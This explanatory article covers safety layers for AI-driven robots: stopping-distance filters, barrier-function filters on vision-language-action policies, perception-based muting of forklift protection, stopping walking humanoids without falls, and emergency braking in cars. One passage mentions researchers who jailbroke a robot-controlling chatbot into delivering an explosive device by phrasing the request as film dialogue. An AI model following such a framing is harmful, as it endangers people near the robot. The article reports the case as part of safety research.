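Consider a mobile robot with the instruction to drive to a pallet. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of ways to check AI commands, uses this example. The learned policy proposes a speed of 1.2 m/s. The robot has a delay of 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and needs a margin of 0.2 metres. The stopping-distance formula gives

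1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m

Something blocks part of the robot's view, and only the first 0.8 metres of floor are reliably clear. The robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. The clear distance minus the stopping distance, h, is therefore −0.15 metres. Because h is negative, the command is outside the safe set.

A stop rule blocks the command, and the robot stands still. A filter looks for the highest speed at which h is zero. Without the margin, 0.6 metres remain for the delay and the braking, so

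0.25v + v²/3.2 = 0.6

which gives v ≈ 1.04 m/s. As the robot moves forward, the permitted speed keeps falling unless its sensors confirm more free floor. With 0.5 metres clear it is 0.66 m/s, and with 0.2 metres clear the robot must stand still.

The filter's output is right only if the robot is moving at 1.04 m/s or less. If it is already moving at 1.2 m/s, it needs 0.75 metres to stop even without the margin, which leaves 5 centimetres of clear floor. It should brake fully instead of slowing to 1.04 m/s. A stop rule is easier to test and suits the last few metres before a person, but further out it would cause too many nuisance stops, so a filter is more useful there.

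Neither method helps if the clear distance is wrong. Suppose the robot uses an old map that shows 3 metres of free floor, but a pallet now stands 0.8 metres ahead. Both checks still allow a speed of 1.2 m/s. This is a silent failure, because no component reports an error and the policy's confidence stays high.

### Authorising each action

Or argues that a safety layer should authorise each action separately, because a high probability in the model's output is not evidence that the action is safe. The layer should approve an action only if the robot's information about its surroundings is reliable, the machine can carry out the action safely and the site's rules permit it. It should also record the evidence for each decision so that an investigator can reconstruct it. If a check fails, the layer can modify the action, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person.

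Applied to the warehouse robot, Or's categories lead to the following checks. The last column is a sensible division of the work.

| Check | Question for the warehouse robot | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Is driving to this pallet what the operator wants? | Once per instruction |
| State | Is the map recent, and do the sensors agree? | For every command |
| Physics | Can the robot stop within the clear distance? | For every command |
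| Timing | Will the command still be safe when the robot carries it out? | For every command |
| Place and rules | May the robot use this aisle now? | Before the trip, and after any change |
| Fallback | Can the robot still stop or reach its exit? | For every command |
| Record | Which evidence led to the decision? | Continuously |

Because the map may be old, the state check can test the action against every position an obstacle could be in, given the uncertainty, and approve it only if it is safe in the worst case. The range of possible positions grows as a measurement gets older. If a person was last seen 0.25 seconds ago, they may now be 0.4 metres closer.

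Or's review synthesises earlier research and has no experiment that tests all these checks together. Requiring every check to pass also means that one mistaken rejection can interrupt the robot. At 20 commands a second, a robot executes 72,000 an hour. If five independent checks each wrongly reject one command in 100,000, they cause about 3.6 interruptions an hour. Slowing down briefly after the first rejection would make most of these harmless.

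### Slow models and old observations

Learned policies run much more slowly than the motor controllers beneath them. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a vision-language-action model called π0.5 on a physical arm at 15 inferences a second, while the low-level controller ran at 1,000 cycles a second, or about 67 cycles for each model output.

Policies run more slowly on smaller computers. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured 343 milliseconds per call for π0.5 on a laptop's built-in graphics processor. Removing unused inputs and halving the number of calculation steps cut this to 177 milliseconds. On the laptop's main processor, one call took 7.8 seconds. Checks that use a language model to interpret the scene are slower than most policies, running about once a second according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

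| Process | Time per cycle | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level controller | 1 ms | 1.6 mm |
| π0.5 in Hu and colleagues' physical tests | 67 ms | 11 cm |
| π0.5 on Agarwal's laptop, shortened | 177 ms | 28 cm |
| π0.5 on Agarwal's laptop, as released | 343 ms | 55 cm |
| Check with a language model | About 1 s | 1.6 m |

The image is even older by the end of an action chunk. In Agarwal's set-up, a chunk contains ten commands of 50 milliseconds each. With a 177-millisecond call, the last command starts 627 milliseconds after the camera took the image, which is long enough for a person to walk about a metre.

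A fast safety layer reduces this danger only if it has newer information than the policy. Agarwal's filter compares every command with the arm's current position, but it updates the hazard's position only every fifth command, or every 250 milliseconds. In his simulations the hazard moved at 5 cm/s, so it travelled little more than a centimetre between updates. A hand reaching at 2 m/s would travel half a metre in that time, so these simulations can't show that the filter protects people.

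### AEGIS and its successors

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and other institutions developed, adds a control barrier function to an existing model without retraining it. It works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at a camera image and names the one object that is most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. A second model finds that object in the image.
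3. Depth measurements give its position and shape, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand.
4. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids.
5. The filter makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the gap open.

The filter's calculation takes 0.356 milliseconds, about a fiftieth of the whole control cycle on a powerful graphics card. To test the filter, the researchers built SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes in which an everyday object stands near the target or in the arm's path. They ran 50 trials in each scene.

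With the arm free to move and rotate its hand, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1% of trials, and AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. Task completion also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, probably because the arm knocked over fewer things in front of its target. On the longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy may behave erratically.

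Almost a third of the trials with AEGIS ended in a collision, despite a mathematical proof that the hand can't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the software has picked the right object and enclosed it completely. In the trials, the models sometimes named the wrong object or misjudged its location, and the software sometimes made the enclosure too small by discarding depth points as errors. AEGIS left the rest of the arm unprotected. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a physical arm in two tasks. They reported that it avoided the obstacles but gave no collision rates.

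*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that applies limits while the model is still generating the action. Across eight SafeLIBERO scenes, this method avoided collisions in about 84% of trials on average, compared with about 75% for AEGIS, whose rate ranged from 32% to 100% depending on the scene. However, it needed an average of 306 steps per trial, compared with 201 for AEGIS.

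Agarwal extended AEGIS to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and to track the hazard's movement in the camera image. He tested this filter in six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard.

| Share of trials | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard displaced by more than 1 mm | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Displaced, with recorded contact with the robot | 53.9% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
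| Task completed | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without displacing the hazard | 29.4% | 44.9% | 50.4% |

A small physical robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 trials with the filter and 13 without it. The sample is small, but the results show the same trend as the simulations.

Better cameras would prevent only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest away, the arm collided in 22.4% of trials with Agarwal's filter. Giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and movement lowered the rate only to 18.4%. Some of the rest may happen because the elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and because the filter only approximately predicts how each part of the arm will move.

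Filters like these are a useful addition because they prevent many collisions and take little computing time. But a light curtain that let a quarter of people through could not serve as a safety function. The filter should reduce how often the robot needs its protective stop, and the stop should work without the filter.

### When no safe correction exists

Sometimes no command satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm can retreat at only 0.25 m/s. Whatever command the filter sends, the gap closes at 1.35 m/s or more. Two obstacles can also leave no valid command, if every movement away from one brings the robot closer to the other.

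Agarwal's software then executes the policy's original command and records the event. This is acceptable in an experiment with a bottle, but it removes the filter when the situation is most dangerous. A robot near people should instead make a protective stop, early enough that standing still is safe. A machine that can't simply stop, such as a drone, must always have a backup manoeuvre available.

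Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In simulations, the method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The method is useful when the backup is too complex to verify in advance, but the checks still depend on correct measurements and an accurate model of the aircraft.

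### Whether distances and speeds are enough

Some dangers don't depend on how close the robot is to an object. According to GRASP Lab, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford argue that a robot has to judge danger from context, because pouring hot water is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand. They also cite an experiment in which researchers got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by phrasing the instructions as film dialogue. A barrier function wouldn't have prevented this, because the robot could have carried the device down an empty corridor at a safe speed.

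The researchers propose written rules for the AI, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safety. Their case for checking at several stages is strong, because a filter at the end receives only a movement command and may have no information about what is in the kettle.

The main objection is that a model that judges context can be wrong, slow or open to manipulation. If it takes a second to recognise a hand under the spout, 50 millilitres of hot water may already have left the kettle at the rate in the earlier example. It may also share the policy's weaknesses. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) relies on the policy's own attention, the internal weights that influence which parts of an image the policy uses, so it may miss a hand that the policy has overlooked.

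Purely geometric filters also have this problem when someone has to choose which objects they avoid. AEGIS can't treat every object as an obstacle, because the robot has to touch its target, so it relies on a vision-language model to pick the hazard. If the scene contains both a glass and a hand, guarding only the "most critical" object leaves the other unprotected. In Agarwal's tests, in the condition where the hazard moved furthest, a plausible but wrong name made the filter guard the wrong object in 6 of 624 trials.

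The two approaches can be combined if the judgement of context can only make the limits stricter. It may slow the robot, increase the distance from a knife or prevent a pour from starting, but it should never raise a speed limit or switch off a scanner. A mistaken judgement then either delays the work or leaves the ordinary limits in force.

When a command is dangerous only in a known context, engineers can often check for that context with a simple measurement. For a robot arm that pours hot water, a sensor could block the pour if it detects any object between the spout and the cup, without a model that can recognize the risk of burns. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of in advance, so a robot with an open-ended range of tasks still needs some judgement of context.

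### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

NVIDIA's safety platform, Halos for Robotics, lets AI perception relax a robot's other protections. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods no longer work as robots move out of safety cages and workplaces become less structured. Its main example is a driverless forklift that loads a trailer. The forklift's own sensors can mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops.

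1. Cameras in the building send images to an AI system, which tracks the forklift and any people.
2. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data, for instance because a lamp has failed.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. If the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the decision logic mutes the forklift's onboard safety system.
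5. If a person enters the loading area or the monitor finds a problem, the decision logic switches the onboard system back on.

The decision logic runs on a "safety island", a part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections, so the logic should keep working if the AI software crashes. NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, has inspected the safety concept.

Engineers conventionally keep parts whose reliability is unproven out of the safety function, as Ding and colleagues did with their humanoid's lidar stop. The methods engineers use to calculate how often a relay fails don't work for calculating how often a neural network will miss a person crouching behind a pallet.

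The isolated chip doesn't solve that problem. If the AI misses the worker, the decision logic receives no report of a person, so it correctly follows its rule and mutes the onboard system. The monitor doesn't help if the image is clear and well lit. If the software discards a late report, it should restore the forklift's protection, just as a watchdog stops a robot when a message is missing.

Even a correct detection may come too late. Suppose a worker appears 2 metres from a forklift that is backing out at 1.5 m/s, and the system takes 0.5 seconds to switch the onboard scanner back on. If the worker walks towards the forklift at 1.6 m/s, they are only 0.45 metres apart by the time the scanner can trigger a stop. The loading area therefore has to extend far enough that the system detects people well before they can reach the forklift.

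NVIDIA's design addresses a real weakness of conventional sensors, since a scanner that can't distinguish a trailer wall from a person causes nuisance stops. But when factories mute a light curtain to let a pallet through, they use simple sensors to confirm that the pallet is there. A learned system that mutes protection should have a similar check, such as a light curtain across every entrance to the loading area that restores the forklift's protection when anyone crosses it. The camera system could then determine when muting is useful, and a missed detection alone would not leave a worker unprotected.

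Learned perception needs much less proof when it is used to add a stop or slow a robot early, because the conventional protection remains in place. A humanoid outside a cage is the harder case. Agility Robotics is building Halos into the system its Digit robot uses to detect people, and has joined NVIDIA's inspection programme ahead of certification by an outside body. If that system is the main protection for people nearby, its rate of missed detections becomes part of the safety function, and Agility will have to show that the rate is low enough.

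## Stopping a humanoid robot without making it fall

Even if a humanoid detects every approaching person in time, it still has to stop without falling on them. Cutting the power, which makes most industrial arms safe, makes a walking robot collapse. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine, such as an arm with spring-applied brakes, stays safe without energy or computation. A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors, sensors and balance software work, so stopping it safely depends on software that nobody has shown to be reliable enough for a safety function.

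Mint reported in July 2026 that humanoid makers knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by these robots. This is weak evidence of safety, because only a few humanoids work in factories so far, and most of those work behind barriers.

### Why a power cut makes a walking robot fall

A robot standing still stays balanced while its centre of mass is above the area under and between its feet. If the power fails, the leg joints go limp and the knees fold. Brakes in the joints would keep the legs stiff, but a walking robot would topple forwards over its front foot because its body would still be moving.

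To come to rest, the robot has to put a foot far enough ahead of its centre of mass. Engineers call this place the capture point. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass on a light leg, its distance ahead is

x = v·√(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is 9.81 m/s². For a robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres, x is 15 centimetres at 0.5 m/s and 30 centimetres at 1 m/s. If its front foot reaches 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, the robot can stop from the lower speed without another step. From the higher speed it needs one more step, and without power it can't take it.

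A load makes this harder. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and can lift 22.7 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it holds such a load half a metre in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 7.5 centimetres, half the 15 centimetres in the example. The robot can lean back to compensate only while its motors have power.

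When a robot of this size falls, its centre of mass drops by perhaps 0.8 metres, which releases about 1,000 joules. The impact energy was 1.6 joules in the earlier example of an arm hitting someone's chest at the permitted speed. Padding and force limits therefore can't make such a fall harmless, so people have to be far enough away that the robot can't land on them.

### How the stride limits the stop

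When both of a walking robot's feet are on the ground, it has a wide base and can slow down quickly. For the rest of each stride, it stands on one foot while the other swings forward, and it usually can't freeze in that position. It has to put the swinging foot down near the capture point before it can settle into a stable stance.

Suppose a stop command arrives just as the robot lifts a foot, with 0.4 seconds left in the step. At 0.5 m/s, the robot moves 20 centimetres before both feet are on the ground. If the command arrived at the end of the step, the robot could start to settle almost at once. A person can walk through a light curtain at any point in the robot's stride, so Ding and colleagues want designers to calculate the separation distance from the slowest case, a stop that begins while the robot is on one foot.

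For an arm on a fixed base, a faster stop usually shortens the separation distance needed around it. But a humanoid that brakes too abruptly can tip over and cause the injury the protective stop was meant to prevent. The designer has to find the shortest stop from which the humanoid can still recover its balance, which depends on its speed, its load and the floor.

### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell for a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor, picks up a one-inch cube and puts it down. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and the light curtain covers the side left open for operators.

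A stop command travels over an industrial wireless network to the robot's onboard computer, where a software version of an industrial controller signals the balance policy to halt. The robot then stands still on both feet until an operator acknowledges the stop.

In a conventional cell, two contactors cut the motor supply to stop the robot, and engineers can calculate how often contactors fail. The G1's cell has no contactors, because cutting the supply would make the robot fall. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to stop category 1. It seems closer to category 2, since the motors need power for as long as the robot stands.

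They also warn that a software fault, a failed sensor or a push can still topple the robot after it has stopped, while it stands and waits. Until someone can quantify that risk, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and how often it stops, and using physical protection against falls.

### The time budget

The time for each stage comes from a data sheet, the system's settings or the researchers' measurements. This table uses the longest value for each stage. The last column assumes that the stop message gets lost, so the robot stops only when its watchdog timer runs out.

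| Stage | Source of the value | Link works | Message lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Data sheet | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module | Setting | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller's program cycle | Measurement | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Wireless link | Measured delay, or watchdog setting | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | Robot's log | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Mechanical stop | High-speed video | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
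| Total | | 1,120 ms | 1,273 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the column for a working link. But a safety distance must also allow for a lost message, so 1.27 seconds is the better figure.

At 1.6 m/s, a person walks 1.8 metres in 1.12 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. Both distances are longer than the cell's shorter side of 1.5 metres, so a curtain at the edge can't protect someone who walks straight in across that side, even if the robot is standing at the far end. The curtain has to stand well outside the cell, or the robot has to stop faster. The mechanical stop would have to take no more than 0.66 seconds to bring the walking distance alone down to 1.5 metres.

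The full separation distance is longer still. The researchers use the older form of ISO 13855, with a single supplement of 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the curtain detects. For a curtain that detects 30 mm objects, this adds 128 mm. The current edition also counts the machine's movement towards the person. If the robot walks towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s and slows evenly over one second, it covers another 0.39 metres if the message is lost. The distance is then about 2.6 metres, without allowing for errors or for the length of the robot's body if it falls.

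The paper's formula for the robot's movement multiplies its speed by the whole 1.1 seconds and then adds the braking distance. This counts the stop twice, so the formula gives a longer distance than necessary, which errs on the safe side.

The mechanical stop takes almost 80% of the 1.27 seconds. Halving it would save 80 centimetres, while a faster light curtain or radio would save a few centimetres at most.

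### Twelve lost signals

The researchers tested the loss of the stop signal in four ways, three times each. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the access point's network cable and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

The result shows that the watchdog works and that the robot can stop safely without a radio link. But 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare, since a robot that fell in one of every five such stops would still get through all 12 without a fall about 7% of the time.

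Ding and colleagues consider the trial times consistent with their budget, but the longest trial took 1.3 seconds, and the budget allows at most 1.21 seconds for the watchdog, reception on the robot and mechanical stop combined. The mechanical stop can therefore probably take longer than 1.0 second. If these three stages take 1.3 seconds and the stages before them take 61 milliseconds, a person could walk 2.2 metres in the total time.

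The researchers had planned 20 to 30 trials for each of eight situations, including someone entering while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. They left several measurements for a later study:

- how far the robot travels before it stops, at different speeds
- how often the system stops the robot without a reason
- how reliably the robot restarts after repeated stops
- how many lost messages the link can tolerate before the watchdog runs out

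They also have no failure rate for the robot's part of the chain. Their stopping times don't separate stops that began on one foot from stops that began on two, although this difference is decisive according to their own analysis.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A robot could avoid some dangerous stops if it could detect that it was about to enter a position from which it couldn't stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a neural network that continuously estimates whether the robot is about to enter such a position. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens developed PRISM, and three of the Siemens researchers also worked on the G1 cell.

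The network estimates the probability that a fixed stopping controller can bring the robot from its current state to a stable stance within a set time, without a fall, a collision or a joint exceeding its limit. In the target stance, both feet are on the ground and the arms are in a default position. If the probability drops below a threshold, the system classifies the state as unstoppable and triggers the stop automatically.

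Collecting examples on a real robot would be slow and destructive, since every failed stop could be a fall. The researchers therefore used simulation:

1. The robot carries out its task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. The system records its movements.
2. The researchers load one recorded moment into a simulator and start the stopping controller from there.
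3. If the simulated robot reaches the stance safely, they label the moment "stoppable". If it falls or hits something, they label it "unstoppable".
4. They train the network on these labels. Each label is only a yes or a no, but if eight of ten stops from similar states succeed, the network's best prediction is 80%.
5. They find the moments where the network's predictions are worst, collect more examples around them and train it again.

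The last step reduces the amount of training data needed. In simulation, PRISM recognised 87.9% of unstoppable states after training on about 7,300 examples. A network trained on a similar number of evenly spaced examples recognised 78.3%, and one trained on about 12,600 evenly spaced examples recognised 89.2%.

The following results come from separate experiments.

| Test | Unstoppable states recognised | Stoppable states recognised |
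|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal floor | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| Simulation, higher friction | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Simulation, most cautious threshold | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Movements of the real G1 | 94.1% | 70.0% |

The friction result is the most worrying for a real workplace. On a normal floor, the feet slip slightly during a hard stop and lose some energy. On a floor with more grip, they hold and the robot tips over its toes. The network's training data included few such falls, so it missed a quarter of the unstoppable states. A new rubber mat or different shoes on the robot could have a similar effect.

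The test on the real G1 used five recorded runs, but the researchers replayed recorded states in a simulator to find out which were stoppable. The 94.1% therefore measures how well the network's predictions match the simulator's results, not how often the real robot would have fallen. PRISM's advantage was smaller on the G1 recordings than in simulation. Training on evenly spaced examples from the same number of runs gave 93.3% for unstoppable states and a better 77.3% for stoppable ones, though it needed two thirds more data.

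Sun and colleagues observed that in most failures the robot stayed standing but its upper body hit something, because the stopping controller moves the arms to their default position without any information about the conveyor. The network rated most walking as safe and most of the danger as lying in the picking and placing phases. A designer could therefore write a stop that leaves the arms where they are during those phases. But because so few of the failures were falls, PRISM's results contain little evidence about stops that begin when the robot is on one foot, which worry Ding and colleagues most.

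### Whether 99% accuracy meets SIL 2

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2 because, with a cautious threshold, it recognises more than 99% of unstoppable states. SILs range from 1 to 4 and serve much the same purpose as performance levels.

The 99% figure does appear in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, SIL 2 requires it to fail in fewer than one in 100 cases. But a monitor on a walking robot works continuously, and for such functions SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

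Suppose the robot completes 20 tasks an hour, each with two phases in which it can't stop safely, and treat each phase as a single test of the monitor. A monitor that misses 0.6% of these phases misses about one every four hours. A miss is dangerous only if a stop becomes necessary during that phase. If this happens in one of 1,000 misses, there is a dangerous failure about every 4,000 hours, or 250 times as often as SIL 2 allows.

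Accuracy on sampled states also doesn't account for equipment failures. If the computer freezes or a camera cable breaks, the monitor recognises nothing, and a SIL assessment has to include how often this happens and whether the system detects it. The researchers measured the 99.4% in simulation, on the same kinds of floor they used for training.

The monitor also has to react shortly before the robot enters an unstoppable state, while a safe stop is still likely. Once the robot is in that state, a stop will probably fail, so recognising it then is too late. Sun and colleagues tested how well the monitor classifies states but left using its output to switch controllers to future work, so they have not measured how many failed stops it would prevent.

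With the cautious threshold, at 99.4%, the monitor also wrongly rejects 38% of the states from which the robot could stop safely. If every rejection triggered a stop, the robot would rarely finish a task.

Ding and colleagues describe the same monitor more carefully. They say it reduces the remaining risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate, which is the better reading. PRISM could help engineers find dangerous phases during development, or slow the robot down before it reaches one, but the separation distance should not depend on it.

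### Sitting down or collapsing

A robot that sits down before its motors switch off doesn't need power to be safe. Agility Robotics chose this approach for Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that the robot can sit with its motors off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that it can also move out of a person's way or stand still.

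Sitting down puts a humanoid robot in a position it can hold through a power cut, whereas standing requires constant control. But the robot needs working legs and enough time to sit. If sitting takes 1.5 seconds, someone who keeps walking covers 2.4 metres in that time. Sitting is therefore suitable when a person approaches from a distance, but it is little use if a knee motor has just failed.

In an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility claimed to have solved the problem of working safely near people. But TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* quotes Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, as saying at the launch that the robot's main computer is part of a safety case the company is still building.

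Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer, relies on a controlled collapse when a leg fails on its 80 kg two-legged robot. Its founder told Mint that if a knee stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it folds up on the spot. A 1.8-metre robot that topples stiffly hits the floor with its head at about 7 m/s, almost two metres from its feet. One that folds up stays near its own footprint, so people can keep a much smaller area clear, though it can still crush a foot or a person kneeling beside it. The founder's description is only a claim about the design, so a site should ask for drop tests with failed joints before it moves a barrier closer.

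### Wheels and barriers

The simplest way to prevent a fall is to use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder promised Mint that the robot "will not fall".

A humanoid robot on a wheeled base can usually stop on a flat floor without falling, but not under every load. The base tips forwards if it brakes harder than g·b/h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.3 metres and h at 0.5 metres, the limit is 5.9 m/s². If the arms lift a heavy box and raise the centre of mass to one metre, the limit falls to 2.9 m/s², so the robot should drive more slowly or brake more gently with its arms up. An engineer can calculate this limit in advance, and a stopped wheeled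 robot stays upright without power. For factories with level floors, a wheeled base is probably the better choice until someone can show how reliably a walking robot stops.

Where a site needs a legged robot, a barrier remains the most dependable protection, but it has to be high enough to contain a robot that falls. Agility's interview with McKinsey describes the barriers around its current robots as about waist-high. A barrier of that height keeps people out, but a tall robot may fall partly over it. If a robot 1.8 metres tall stands half a metre from a one-metre barrier and topples stiffly against it, about 70 centimetres of its body extends past the top edge, and its head ends up 30 centimetres beyond the barrier. Outstretched arms reach further. To prevent this, the designer needs a taller barrier or a strip of floor inside it that the robot can't enter.

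### A standard for robots that need power to stand

Existing standards don't cover these robots. In its proposal for a new one, ISO explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the standard for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They include four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels, but not a wheeled base that stands by itself. ISO deliberately defined the group by its stability. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of A3, the American automation association, told a conference on humanoids that the industry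 finds it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid because the number of arms, legs and wheels varies.

The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots in homes, robots that a person steers the whole time, and robots that handle dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating the robot into a workplace, which raises questions such as where to put a light curtain.

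ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, so publication is due around May 2028. Franklin regards this as fast for a standard and reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the project by February 2026. The text has since reached the committee draft stage, in which national bodies comment on it. A vote among 89 member countries follows, according to TecnoAndroid. A parallel European project to adopt the standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

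techAU reports that Agility expects to give its first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. Both dates fall before ISO 25785-1 is due. Agility is contributing to that standard and to a North American technical report, so the robot's design may already match much of the final text, but customers can't yet check it against agreed requirements. A site that wants to remove its barriers in 2027 should at least ask for stopping times measured with the robot on one foot, carrying its heaviest load, on a floor like the site's own.

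## Stopping a self-driving car safely

A car won't fall over when it stops, as a humanoid robot can, but it may be hit by a lorry or block an ambulance. A self-driving car therefore has two separate tasks. Avoiding a collision takes a second or two and usually means braking as hard as possible. Ending a trip that the car can't finish takes from a few seconds to several minutes, because the car has to choose a place to stop and get there.

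### Braking in time

At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, needs 12 metres to stop once its brakes act. If it takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it travels 4 metres before braking and needs about 16 in all. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the danger and press the pedal travels 21 metres before braking and needs about 33.

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car with the 0.3-second response stops almost 4 metres short. The slower driver hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, before the brakes act. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², even the car with the faster response hits the pedestrian, at about 21 km/h.

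Automatic emergency braking (AEB) achieves the short response by acting without the driver. Designs vary, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. A radar measures the distance and closing speed of objects ahead, and a camera helps to classify them.
2. Software combines several measurements into a track, so that one stray reflection doesn't trigger the brakes.
3. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. For a stationary car 30 metres ahead, at 50 km/h, this is 2.2 seconds.
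4. A warning alerts the driver.
5. If the driver doesn't react, the system demands full braking while it can still avoid the collision. In this example, the last chance comes at 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds.
6. An electric pump or booster raises the pressure in the brake lines, and the pads grip the discs.

Building brake pressure may take 0.2 of the 0.3 seconds, which leaves only 0.1 seconds to recognise someone who steps out suddenly. Some cars save time by pressing the pads lightly against the discs as soon as a collision seems likely.

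A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it skips the warning and brakes. Its emergency braking should run separately from the learned policy and use its own measurements of what is ahead, for the same reason that a robot's safety layer should.

### The cost of false braking

A nuisance stop in a factory mostly wastes working time, but on a motorway it can cause a crash. Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, and another car is following one second, or 28 metres, behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first while travelling 43 km/h faster.

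A system that decides 20 times a second whether to brake makes about 29 million decisions in 400 hours of driving, roughly a year's use. If one in a million wrongly triggers the brakes, the car makes 29 unnecessary emergency stops a year. Requiring five more measurements before braking would prevent most of them, unless something such as a shadow causes the same error in every measurement. But it would also delay every necessary stop by a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres.

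False braking already happens on the road. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports on an investigation into Freightliner trucks by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The regulator had received 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers also blamed overpass shadows and guardrails on curves for false braking. These complaints don't establish how often the fault occurs.

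### US and UN requirements for emergency braking

The US standard, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the standard's speed limits and the dispute over its deadline. The UN rule for cars and vans, Regulation 152, is older and less demanding.

| Requirement | FMVSS 127 (US) | UN Regulation 152, 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for a vehicle ahead | 10–145 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
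| Brakes for a pedestrian | 10–73 km/h | 20–60 km/h |
| Must avoid a stationary vehicle in tests | Up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Up to about 40 km/h |
| Date | September 2029 for most manufacturers | In force since January 2020 |

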